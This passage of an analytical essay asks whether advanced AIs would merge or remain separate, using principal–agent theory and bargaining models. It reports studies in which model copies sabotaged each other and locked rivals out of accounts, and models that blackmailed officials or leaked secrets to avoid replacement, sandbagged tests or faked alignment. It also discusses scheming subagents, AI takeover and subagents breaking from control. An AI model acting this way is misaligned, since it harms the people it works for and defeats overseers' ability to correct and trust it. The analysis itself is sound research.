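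Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 3, a checker bids 4, and the reward is 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the executor, so it gains 1. The executor pays 3 and receives 4 from the checker, so it also gains 1. The checker pays 4 and collects 10, so it gains 6. An agent can therefore profit from a useful early step even though the reward comes at the end. Agents also pay regular rent. The system deletes those that go bankrupt and makes altered copies of the richest ones.

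On financial research questions, the market of specialists averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with access to all the tools. The market's average fell to 48.0% without the auction, and to 26.0% when the system stopped replacing bankrupt agents with new variants. Most of the benefit seems to have come from trying out new agents, and less from the bidding.

On a set of math problems, Qi and colleagues' agents averaged 43.9% across runs, below the 51.9% of a single unrestricted agent using the same model. Their reported rise from 15.9% to 57.0% uses the score of the best run. John (2026) writes in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that the researchers have tested only societies of 10 to 17 agents and have not yet compared them with a stronger single model that uses the same amount of computing.

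Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with access to every tool, to see whether it would take over. The number of generalists grew briefly, then fell back to one, while the specialists multiplied. This is limited evidence for plurality, because every agent ran on the same model with different instructions and worked on tasks the researchers had chosen. The agents' money was a way of keeping score, and the researchers could change the rules or delete any agent.

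The experiment is closer to Hanson's firm with a dozen divisions than to an economy of independent owners. If prices help a system use scattered knowledge, a merged agent could hold auctions among its own parts. Hayek's argument then gives a merged agent a reason to decentralize, and it counts against merging only if internal prices work worse than prices between independent owners. They might, since a division that can't keep its profits has less at stake, but parts that already share a goal may be careful without profits.

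### When adding agents helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic study of the question, found that the answer depends heavily on the task. It compared single agents with four kinds of team: one whose agents never communicated, one whose agents debated as equals, one directed by a coordinator, and one that combined a coordinator with direct contact between agents. The study ran 260 combinations of model, team and test, using six tests in all, and gave teams and single agents similar amounts of computing.

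On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better. The agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately, and the coordinator combined what they found. On a planning test set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the stone into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither task needed a separate agent.

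The teams also used more tokens, from 58% more when the agents worked independently to 515% more when they had both a coordinator and direct contact with each other. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents generally stopped helping on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds, teams will stop being useful on today's tasks as models improve, though people may then give AIs harder ones. The newest models in the main tests, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. The teams had at most four agents, so the study can't show what happens in large organizations.

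Other researchers suspect that many reported gains from teamwork come from extra computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked nine studies in which teams had often beaten one quick answer from a single model. Compared with several answers from that model, or with a single model given a similar budget, the teams trailed by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern for questions that take several steps of reasoning. With equal thinking budgets, one agent matched or beat five kinds of team, unless something had damaged its ability to use the information available to it.

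Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when all the agents have seen the same evidence, messages between them can't contain any new information about the answer. Talking may still help, but only as a way of thinking longer. Messages can add information when the agents know different things. Suppose that three agents each see one coin toss and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the tosses leaves the odds at 50–50, but knowing all three gives the answer.

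Groups of agents often fail to combine what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests the AI company ran on its own Claude models. In one test, groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as which property to buy. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the better option. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models chose it between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts chose it almost every time.

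This is the best evidence here that one mind can outperform several that share a goal. The test compares the group with an agent that already has all the facts, so it leaves out the work of gathering them. The 85% figure doesn't belong in Williamson's model either, because the researchers designed the common facts to mislead. But the result shows that copies of one model can lose a lot of information between them, even with no reason to deceive each other. The gap between Mythos 5 and the others suggests that better models may lose much less.

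Larger groups had mixed results. Anthropic's researchers had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, coordinating through a shared forum. The group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working alone found 21 with 6.5 million. But the lone agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's flaws were outside it. Within the core, the two methods found roughly as many flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found many that the other missed.

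The same researchers asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. A game is harder to divide because the agents' code has to fit together. With 80 agents, two older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code and completed few of them. Some newer models completed most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared code and still got their changes accepted, though all the models produced bad games.

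### What these teams can't show about rivals

In almost all of these experiments, the agents had one owner and worked on one task, so the results compare two ways of organizing a single system. A merged agent could use a team for financial analysis and a single agent for planning, and so could each of two rivals that never merged. The results therefore don't show whether the rivals should combine their property.

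The results bear on how much of its resources a merged agent would use to run itself, but only at a small scale. In Williamson's model, 80 agents in groups of ten need just two layers of supervision, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about losses across six layers, the depth at issue in the argument about giant systems.

One of Anthropic's tests did involve conflict. The researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the other two. The copies soon sabotaged one another, locking rivals out of their accounts and writing programs that shut down competing work. With each of two older models, most runs ended in a lockout or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up their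 assignments.

These truces resemble treaties more than mergers, and they suggest that more capable models can settle a conflict without becoming one agent. But the models had no way to merge. Their goals came from instructions they had only just received, and the losers lost nothing lasting by giving them up. Agents with their own goals and a lot of property to lose might be much less willing to accept the result of a contest, or might prefer a merger that left all of them with something.

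### Cheaper contracts

AI could also make it cheaper for agents to stay separate. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from Coase's idea that the cost of using markets shapes firms. Much of that cost is human labor spent on learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep them. AI agents may be able to do all of this for very little. An agent could start negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday home in the summer of 2027, hold many negotiations at once, and never get tired.

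Agents could also make it easier to exchange sensitive information. Shahidi and colleagues describe a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears that asking will count against her. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every question the law allows and passing on only the relevant answers, asking about maternity leave reveals nothing about her. A similar arrangement might let two powerful AIs find out whether a deal is possible without showing each other all their plans.

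They also describe how easy bargaining can backfire. If applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive far more applications than they can read. Sellers may make their prices deliberately confusing, and a buyer's agent may hide information to get a better price. Anthropic's researchers saw crowding even among agents that did not have rival owners. The agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run, they sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

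Shahidi and colleagues, who set superintelligence aside, expect AI to greatly change what firms make and what they buy. If AI only made contracts cheaper, firms would shrink. But it could also supervise workers, write reports and keep track of a thousand projects, which would make large firms cheaper to run. Coase, who had noticed this about the telephone, wrote that most inventions change both the cost of contracting and the cost of running a firm, and that whether firms grow or shrink depends on which cost changes more.

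The carmaker shows how this works. It made six parts when contracts cost $6 each and supervision cost $1 for the first part, $2 for the second, and so on. Here is what happens when AI reduces these costs:

| Change | Cost of each contract | Cost of supervising the first, second and third part | Parts the carmaker makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 | $1, $2, $3 | 6 |
| Contracts cost half as much | $3 | $1, $2, $3 | 3 |
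| Supervision costs half as much | $6 | $0.50, $1, $1.50 | 12 |
| Both cost half as much | $3 | $0.50, $1, $1.50 | 6 |

Fast communication, tireless checking and readable minds make it easier for separate agents to contract with each other, as well as easier to manage one merged system. Plurality is therefore more likely to last if contracting gets easier at least as quickly as management does.

The parts of a merged agent have no reason to hide things from one another, provided they really share its goal, and contracts can't copy that advantage. But contracts let each agent run a smaller system, with fewer layers and less to summarize. The advantage of sharing a goal should outweigh this if AIs lose almost nothing between layers, but if they keep losing a few percent per layer, it has to be worth more than a few percent for every tenfold increase in the system's size.

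Cheaper coordination also reduces how much merging can save. The carmaker saved $15 a year by making six parts. If both costs fell by half, it would still make six parts but save only $7.50, and if both fell by 90%, it would save $1.50. If reorganizing to make those parts cost $60 once, the carmaker would recover this in 4 years at the original costs, in 8 years after they halved, and in 40 years after they fell by 90%. For two AIs that were very good at both contracts and management, merging might still save something each year, but too little to justify the expense and danger of handing everything over.

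## Whether a merged system can control the agents it delegates to

Separate owners spend resources on contracts because either side may cheat. A merged system avoids this only if its own parts do what it wants. C, the agent that A and B built to pursue a mixture of telescopes and rice, would have to run many sites at once, so it would hand most of the work to subagents. Any subagent that wanted something other than that mixture could waste or take the resources C gave it. C would therefore have to watch its subagents, as A and B had to watch each other before they merged.

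### The principal–agent problem

Economists call this difficulty the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a landlord, delegates work to an agent, such as a builder. The builder's aims differ from the landlord's, and the landlord can't see everything the builder does or knows. Both conditions matter, because a builder who wanted exactly what the landlord wants could safely work unobserved, and a landlord who saw everything could refuse to pay for bad work.

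If a builder leaves out the insulation and closes the wall, economists call the problem hidden action, or moral hazard. If the builder has never repaired a roof and conceals this until the landlord has signed the contract, the problem is hidden information, or adverse selection.

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, which includes setting budgets and rules as well as inspecting the work. The agent may spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing good conduct or promising compensation for bad conduct. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions aren't the best ones for the principal. Suppose a landlord pays $200 to inspect a builder's work on a roof, the builder pays $100 for insurance in the landlord's favor, and the finished roof is still worth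 $150 less than it could have been. Agency costs total $450, and the $150 residual loss is agency slack expressed in money.

Agents can also earn more when their effort can't be observed. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who sees how much gold a miner finds but not how hard he works. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. Suppose the miner would work hard for $30 if the owner could watch him. If the owner can't, he has to offer a bonus for good finds instead. Hard work adds only a one-in-three chance of earning the bonus, so the bonus has to be $90. The miner then earns $60 on average, and the extra $30 is an agency rent. After paying the bonus, the owner still averages $1,440, compared with $1,000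 from a miner who takes it easy.

In a human economy, a rent only transfers money between people, but for C it is closer to a pure loss, because a subagent with different goals would spend the rent on something neither founder wanted.

Jensen and Meckling thought agency costs arose at every level of management and in any cooperative effort. Separate agents therefore face them too, because A and B would need subagents even if they had never merged.

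### How much checking it takes

Suppose a subagent can divert resources to its own ends. It gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 90 if an inspector catches it. If inspectors catch it with probability p, diverting is worth

(1 − p) × 10 − p × 90 = 10 − 100p

This is positive as long as p is below 0.1, so checks have to catch a diversion at least 10% of the time to deter it. If the worst penalty C can impose is only 10, the value becomes 10 − 20p, and checks have to catch it at least half the time. In general, a subagent that gains G by diverting and loses L when caught stays honest if the chance of catching it is at least G / (G + L).

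A penalty works only if the subagent cares about it. C could delete a subagent or cut its computing time, but a subagent that expects to be replaced next week has little to lose. If C promised it 30 units of computing time and withdrew them if it caught the subagent misbehaving, the loss would rise from 10 to 40 and the required detection rate would fall from 50% to 20%. The 30 units would be an agency rent.

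Suppose each check costs 2 and always reveals a diversion. The table shows how much C spends on checks in each period, and what happens if better tools cut the cost of a check to 0.02.

| Subagents | Cost of one check | Total if the penalty is 90 | Total if the penalty is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

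If a check reveals only half of all diversions, C has to check twice as often. With a penalty of 10, that means checking every subagent in every period, and if checks are any less reliable, no amount of checking is enough.

The inspectors are subagents too, so C has to inspect them as well. These extra layers add little work because each is much smaller than the one below it. If each inspector can cover 20 others, a million workers need 50,000 inspectors, who need 2,500 inspectors, and so on, for a total of about 52,600 inspectors. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organizations limit agency problems by separating those who approve and monitor decisions from those who propose them and carry them out. Inspection fails if inspectors and workers secretly cooperate.

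The total amount of checking needed rises in proportion to the number of subagents, but so, roughly, does the work they do. If A and B each had 500 subagents, together they would need as many checks as C would need for 1,000. The difficulty of control is therefore a reason against merging only if each subagent is harder to control in a large system than in a small one.

A merged system might have more trouble controlling its agents, partly because a large system loses more of its head's intent as orders pass between layers. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break an obvious rule, so they may pass on a mistaken order without questioning it. A system without rivals also has no other system's subagents to compare its own with. If A and B are separate systems, and A's subagents grow 6 tonnes of rice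 on a plot while B's grow 10 on a similar one, A learns that something is wrong without inspecting anything.

Other considerations favor the large system. It can spread the cost of developing inspection tools over more subagents, and no rival remains to bribe them. It also avoids common agency, in which one agent answers to several principals who want different things. Separate owners who jointly set up an enforcer for their treaty would face that problem, since each might try to win the enforcer over.

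Merging can also reveal actions that contracts leave hidden. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyzes a client who pays another party's AI agent a share of the value of its output, but can't see which model the agent ran or how many tokens it used. Suppose a cheap model produces work worth 60 and costs 5 to run, while a better one produces work worth 100 and costs 25. The agent uses the better model only if its share is at least 50%, which leaves the client with 50. If the client pays just enough to cover the cheap model, it keeps 55. So the client chooses the cheap model, although the better one would create 75 after costs instead of 55. An owner who ran the agent directly could choose the better model and keep all 75.

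### Hidden information in teams of AIs

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat teams of AI agents as principal–agent problems. They define a delegated system as one in which a principal agent divides a task among subagents, observes what they hand back, and combines it into a single result.

They first argue that subagents will know things the principal doesn't. Each subagent reads different material, and a language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. A subagent's explanations may not match its actual reasoning, and nobody can reliably infer that reasoning from the billions of numbers inside it. They then argue that some relevant information will stay hidden because fully informing the principal would take a lot of computation. The principal would have to process every document, tool call and line of reasoning from every subagent.

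This part of the argument shows persuasively that seeing everything takes a lot of resources, but a principal rarely needs to see everything. In the example above, catching one diversion in ten is enough. Checking a result can also take far less work than producing it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a delegator can check a mathematical proof automatically, whereas checking open-ended research takes extensive supervision or a lot of trust. The problem is therefore worst where C can't easily tell good work from bad.

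Rauba and colleagues next consider subagents whose aims conflict with the principal's. Researchers who study AI deception call the covert pursuit of such aims "scheming." Rauba and colleagues match one form of scheming, in which an agent misbehaves now and hides it, to moral hazard, and another, in which an agent behaves well until it has gained trust and power, to adverse selection. They conclude that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if a subagent's aims differ from the principal's, it has private information, and it knows when somebody is watching.

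Their evidence that such conflicts occur comes mostly from tests in which models deceived people. They cite simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or achieve their goals. These results show that the behavior is possible in situations researchers designed to provoke it, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work.

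The extension to AI principals is a conjecture, which Rauba and colleagues describe as forward-looking. They don't specify what a scheming subagent would gain or lose, so they can't calculate when scheming would benefit it. They also acknowledge that it's unclear what a contract between two language models would be. The remedies they offer are research questions, such as how to get agents to reveal their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues say that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests or pretended to share their trainers' aims.

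### Departures without a hidden agenda

Subagents can fail their principal even when they have no selfish goals. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams built from the same model. Some tasks were to write a business plan, such as one to increase a regional bank's profits, and others were to write software. In each task, a harmful solution could score better on the business goal.

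With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but kept less closely to the ethical guidelines that Anthropic had trained the model to follow. People rated the ethics of a sample of the business plans from 0 to 1. The teams' plans averaged 0.38, and the single agents' plans averaged 0.72.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work into narrow subtasks, and the subagents tended to drop any constraint the manager hadn't written into the subtask. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no response, and their colleagues then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a news recommender that would spread as much misinformation as possible. The agent reviewing the proposal had designed a more balanced recommender but approved this one without comment.

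With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics scores still trailed the single agents', but the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business plans and from 0.15 to 0.01 on a medical task. On the news recommender, it stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models, although one of them scored low on ethics even when working alone.

So a merged system can't assume that a team will respect every limit that its members would respect individually. But nothing in the experiment limits this problem to merged systems, and A and B would have the same trouble with their own teams if they stayed separate. Better training may also remove much of the problem, as the improvement between two versions of one model suggests. Separate ownership would help if an outsider noticed what the team's own reviewer let through.

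*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes measuring this kind of failure against the principal's mandate, meaning everything the principal authorized and ruled out, instead of against success at the task. By that standard, a team that increases a bank's profits through illegal lending still produces an agency loss. A merged system with a mixed goal could face a similar problem. If C tells a subagent only to maximize rice, the subagent could do very well at its task while using up land that C was saving for telescopes.

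### Hanson's case that the losses are modest

The size of these losses also matters, and Hanson addressed it in an argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AIs become very good at reaching easily measured targets, such as reported profits or low complaint counts, while people gradually lose control over what happens. In that future, some AIs would also seek influence for its own sake.

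Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this contradicted a large body of research on principals and agents. He thought it plausible that agency losses, the losses from imperfect control, stay a constant fraction of the activity, so that principals lose about twice as much when agents do twice as much for them. For better agents to leave people worse off, that fraction would have to rise enormously, and he knew of no research that supported this.

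Hanson listed many things that economists have found make agents harder to control, including actions and information that stay hidden from other agents as well as from the principal, results that depend heavily on luck, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. Intelligence wasn't on the list. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and Hanson said these models typically lead to "limited and modest" rents and failures. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom would do worse by choosing a more capable manager.

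Estimates for companies partly support him. Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2012) found that conflicts between managers and shareholders costing 1.5% of share value on average would be enough to explain how much companies borrow. *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* finds that such conflicts lower total firm value by 1.7%. But *Firm Value and Managerial Incentives* (2000) estimates that the average firm is worth about 16% less than it would be if it were run purely to maximize its value. Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2016), in *Agency Conflicts Around the World*, describe the costs as large and say they vary widely across firms and countries.

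All four estimates concern companies with human managers, and none counts the losses at each level below the top. They also measure the total loss, but the choice between merging and staying separate depends on how much merging would change that loss. If A and B each lose 10% of their output to their own subagents and C loses 11%, merging adds only one percentage point to the loss.

### Assumptions that AI may not meet

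The models behind Hanson's argument usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if the principal can't see which one the agent takes. That assumption is doubtful for advanced AI. A typical model covers an employee who may work or shirk, but not one who could destroy the firm in a way the owner has never thought of. Safety researchers worry most about such unforeseen actions, and models that leave them out can't show that they are unlikely.

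Most principal-agent models assume that the principal is at least as intelligent as the agent, so they provide little evidence about a principal who understands far less. They also assume that courts will enforce contracts, which may not hold if the agents are stronger than the courts. Small changes in these models' assumptions often change their results a good deal, so a modest loss for the principal in one setting doesn't imply a modest loss in another.

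Agency rents also don't measure what agents later do with their gains. A guard who is slightly overpaid for ten years costs his employer little, but he could use his savings to buy weapons and take over the house. Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents, because AIs that earned ordinary rents for long enough could end up with great influence.

Edward V of England was a real example of Hanson's child monarch. He became king in 1483 at twelve, with his capable uncle Richard as his protector, and within three months Richard had taken the throne. Adult rulers have also lost their thrones to advisers, so this one case doesn't show that weak principals do worse. But it shows that the worst losses happen when the agent is strong enough to replace the principal, a possibility that models assuming a working court rule out.

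These objections apply mainly to humans who delegate to AIs cleverer than themselves. C would be in a much better position because it could be at least as capable as its subagents, and it could enforce its own rules by controlling their computers, without needing a court. Subagents might still act in ways C hadn't foreseen, since one that had spent years on one kind of machine might see possibilities that C had missed. Still, Hanson's estimate fits a merged AI better than it fits the human principals he was writing about.

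Hanson expects many agents to last, but if he is right that the losses from delegation are modest, one argument for that outcome becomes weaker. We can't count on delegation being wasteful enough to make large systems fall apart.

### Copies as subagents

Dai's idea of a company staffed by copies that share one aim gives people who expect merging a stronger reply than the claim that losses are modest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a similar company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of work. A central AI would keep sending out specialized copies and absorbing what they learn. He writes that such a firm would have "no principal-agent problem".

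Patel gives only a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms would work. He also expects the problem to get worse for shareholders, who would know as little as they do today while the AI managers knew everything. Founders who merged but survived as beneficiaries of the new agent would be in the same position and would have to rely on the goal they had written into it.

The reply is strongest for identical copies that do short tasks. C can test one copy thoroughly and learn a good deal about all of them, and it can replace any copy that misbehaves. The copies must also share a goal, since the three Claude copies in Anthropic's experiment sabotaged one another when they had rival assignments. Copies share flaws too, so a copy that inspects the others will have the same blind spots. They may also find it easier than unrelated agents to coordinate a deception, one of the dangers on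 Hanson's list.

Controlling specialized subagents is less of an independent obstacle to merging than it first appears. These subagents are harder to vouch for, because training a copy to run a chip factory may change more than its knowledge of chips. C would then have to check whether the new specialist still pursued the original mixture. But the case for merging already depends on A and B being able to check a new agent's goal with little effort when they built C, and C could presumably use the same method on its specialists. If the method didn't work, A and B would have had little reason to trust C and probably wouldn't have merged.

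However, A and B inspect C only once, before it starts work, whereas C has to inspect a learning subagent repeatedly. Long-lived subagents are the hardest to check because they accumulate experience that C hasn't seen.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how well AI agents keep an assigned goal. The agents managed a simulated investment fund and were told to maximize profit, but they also received messages urging them to favor companies with low emissions. Almost all of the newer models kept to the goal for 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had the models take over from an older one that had already strayed, and showed them its record. Several continued to stray, and others recognized the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered across all versions of this test. The test is a small simulation, but it suggests that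 a subagent's successors can stray after seeing its record, even when their instructions haven't changed.

C could avoid bad records by regularly replacing subagents with clean copies, but it would lose what they had learned. If a new subagent needs 10 days to learn local conditions and does nothing useful meanwhile, replacing it every 100 days wastes 10% of its time, and replacing it every 1,000 days wastes 1%. Frequent replacement also leaves a subagent with less to lose, so threats work less well and C has to check more often. C could preserve the experience by absorbing everything the old copy knew, but it would first have to check that it wasn't absorbing the distortion too.

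Distance limits what C can do about a subagent that it knows has gone wrong. If C were near the Sun, it would wait more than eight years for an answer from a subagent near the closest other star. By then the subagent could have fortified its position, so C could impose only a small penalty, while the subagent could gain everything under its control. With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 10, by the formula, C must catch a diversion 99% of the time to deter it. If C can't punish the subagent at all, even certain detection won't deter it.

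A subagent that broke away would be a new owner with its own goals, so poor control could bring plurality back after a successful merger. This risk gives C a reason to send out only subagents whose goals it has checked very carefully, or to send none. It is a weaker reason for two distant agents to refuse to merge, because if they stay separate, each already faces a neighbor it can't command and whose goals differ from its own.

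## Whether rivals could complete a merger without being cheated

A and B have to hand C everything they own before it has any subagents to control. If A goes first, B may keep its own resources and take A's. This danger is part of F, the one-off cost of merging, and could stop a merger that both founders want. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states, which also have no court above them.

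### Why a deal both sides want can fail

War destroys resources, so there should be a peaceful split that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to agree on such a split. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its strength and a reason to hide or exaggerate that strength. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side has secrets.

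Suppose A and B compete for resources worth 100. Each has a 0.5 probability of winning a fight, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so neither will accept less than 40. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting, including a merger worth 50 to each.

Now suppose the plan requires A to hand some of its resources to B first, which cuts A's chance of winning to 0.2.

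| | A's chance of winning | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| After the handover | 0.2 | 10 | 70 |

After the handover, B won't settle for less than 70, because it could get that by fighting. That leaves at most 30 for A, and B may offer little more than the 10 that A could get by fighting. A can secure 40 by fighting before the handover, so it won't hand anything over. B may sincerely promise 50, but A can see that B will have a reason to break the promise once it is stronger.

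Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general rule for such cases. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. Here the surplus is 100 − 40 − 40 = 20, and the handover raises B's value from fighting by 30. If A's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.4, B's value from fighting would have risen by 10, and B could still have kept a promise to give A 50. Powell's full version covers many periods and discounts the later ones.

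Power can also shift when nobody hands anything over. Fearon described two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Assadi's argument for respecting property doesn't apply here because it relied on later punishment, and a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

If two sides are dividing 100 and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, attacking is worth 55 to either side, and no split can give both of them that much. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that Powell's analysis treats waiting as a large and rapid loss of power, because a side that waits lets its opponent strike first.

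Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. Europe's leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first in July 1914, but he found no sign that they thought an attack was inevitable regardless of any agreement. He thought it more plausible that the advantage makes other disputes harder to settle. But a merger could create a large first-strike advantage where none existed, for example while both sides are moving their weapons and can't use them.

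### Whether it is enough to know who would win

Some people expect AIs to avoid war by agreeing on how it would end. In the discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, one participant argued that two sides go to war only if they lack common knowledge of who would win, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. If they had this knowledge, they would skip the war and avoid its losses. The participant thought that AIs might be better than humans at establishing it, and would then reach deals more often.

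Dai answered this claim with his example of the ten-sided die, in which the stronger country could attack even after losing the roll. He also considered a deal in which the weaker country surrenders and is compensated for its 10% chance of winning, but the stronger country could seize the compensation after taking over.

Fearon's account of preventive war supports Dai. A declining state may attack a rising rival even though both agree about how strong each is now and will be later. It fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. Powell pointed to long civil wars, in which fighters usually come to understand each other's abilities and determination within a few years. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

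Other participants added that both sides would have to agree on how much damage the war would do, and that AIs' ability to deceive each other might improve as quickly as their ability to detect deception. One noted that a government can gain power and prestige from a war while ordinary people suffer the losses. Powell modeled a similar case, in which a ruling faction chooses war because winning would help it stay in power, although the country as a whole would do better to settle. Human managers who control an AI could likewise block a merger if they would lose their positions.

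Common knowledge removes one cause of war, and it could help A and B agree on the weights in C's goal. But it gives B no reason to hand over its resources once A has done so.

### The openings for cheating

In another online discussion, a participant who expected AIs to merge described how two of them could bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it at a site they both monitored, gradually transfer all their resources to it and then shut down. Each stage, from the bargaining to the shutdown, gives them a chance to cheat.

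| Stage | How a founder could cheat |
|---|---|
| Bargaining | Exaggerate its strength to get a larger weight, or prolong the talks while it builds weapons |
| Design | Hide a flaw in C that it can exploit later |
| Construction | Substitute different code or parts, so that C is not the agent both sides approved |
| Transfer | Keep its own resources after the other founder has handed over its share |
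| Shutdown | Leave a copy of itself running with a hidden reserve |

Bargaining can fail even if neither founder wants to cheat. A founder with a secret military advantage could claim a larger weight, but proving the advantage might destroy it. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses, and Russian leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, but it couldn't use what it knew to get better terms. The Russians had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

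The participant who described the merger thought AIs could solve this. B could commit in advance to giving A a larger share if an agreed check confirmed A's advantage. A critic replied that A would give B information just by revealing that it had an advantage, and that the advantage might be a way to cheat on the commitment itself.

Another participant argued that B could make such a commitment visible only by revealing its successor's source code, and with it B's own secrets. On this view, the two sides would need a neutral arbiter that already controlled all the relevant resources, so they would have to merge before they could bargain. But they would not need to merge first, since A and B could build a small, isolated program that examined the evidence, answered yes or no, and then deleted itself. Both would still have to trust that program, which is a smaller version of the problem of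 trusting C.

The critic also worried about an arms race. If a founder's share depends on how much damage it could do, each founder has a reason to build more weapons before the talks. The defender of merging answered that both sides would foresee the race and settle as if it had already happened. That works only if they agree on how the race would have gone, and they can't test their forecasts without running the race.

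The critic singled out the final stage as a weak point because one founder may not shut down even if both promise to do so at the same moment. But a founder that keeps running after the transfer is dangerous only if it held back weapons or has a hidden way to control C, so most of the danger in the last stage comes from undetected cheating in earlier ones.

The critic's broader objection was that almost every business deal they had seen involved some cheating, by a new method each time, so no list of precautions could be complete. The defender replied that an AI could devise a far more secure process than a human could, in which any deviation would help the other side. But better planning would also help an AI that wanted to cheat, and nobody in the discussion explained why the honest side would gain more from it. Several remedies are meant to make cheating unprofitable, and some make considerable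 progress toward that.

### Ways to make cheating unprofitable

The simplest method is for A and B to take turns transferring small slices. Suppose each slice shifts the odds by one percentage point. If A hands over a slice and B keeps its own, B's chance of winning a fight rises to 0.51, and fighting is worth 41 to B. Finishing the merger is worth 50, so B does better by handing over its slice. B has a reason to cheat only if a single slice raises its chance above 0.6.

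Small steps work only if both sides take them. Powell describes a model, also by Fearon, in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. But the state that gives way never gets more than it could have gotten by fighting, so it gradually loses ground without a war. B therefore has to match every slice. Matching has a precedent in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory were supposed to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

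A hostage is something that B places under A's control and will lose if it cheats. In the handover example, B can get 70 by cheating and 50 by keeping its word, so a hostage worth more than 20 to B would deter it. The hostage should be worth little to A, or A might be tempted to keep it. Different goals make such hostages easier to find, since B's best rice seeds would be useless to an agent that only wants telescopes.

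AIs have some problems with hostages that medieval kings didn't have. B can keep a copy of any data or software it pledges, so a digital hostage gives A little protection unless its value depends on secrecy. B may also expect to recapture a physical hostage when it wins the war, so A must be able to destroy it quickly.

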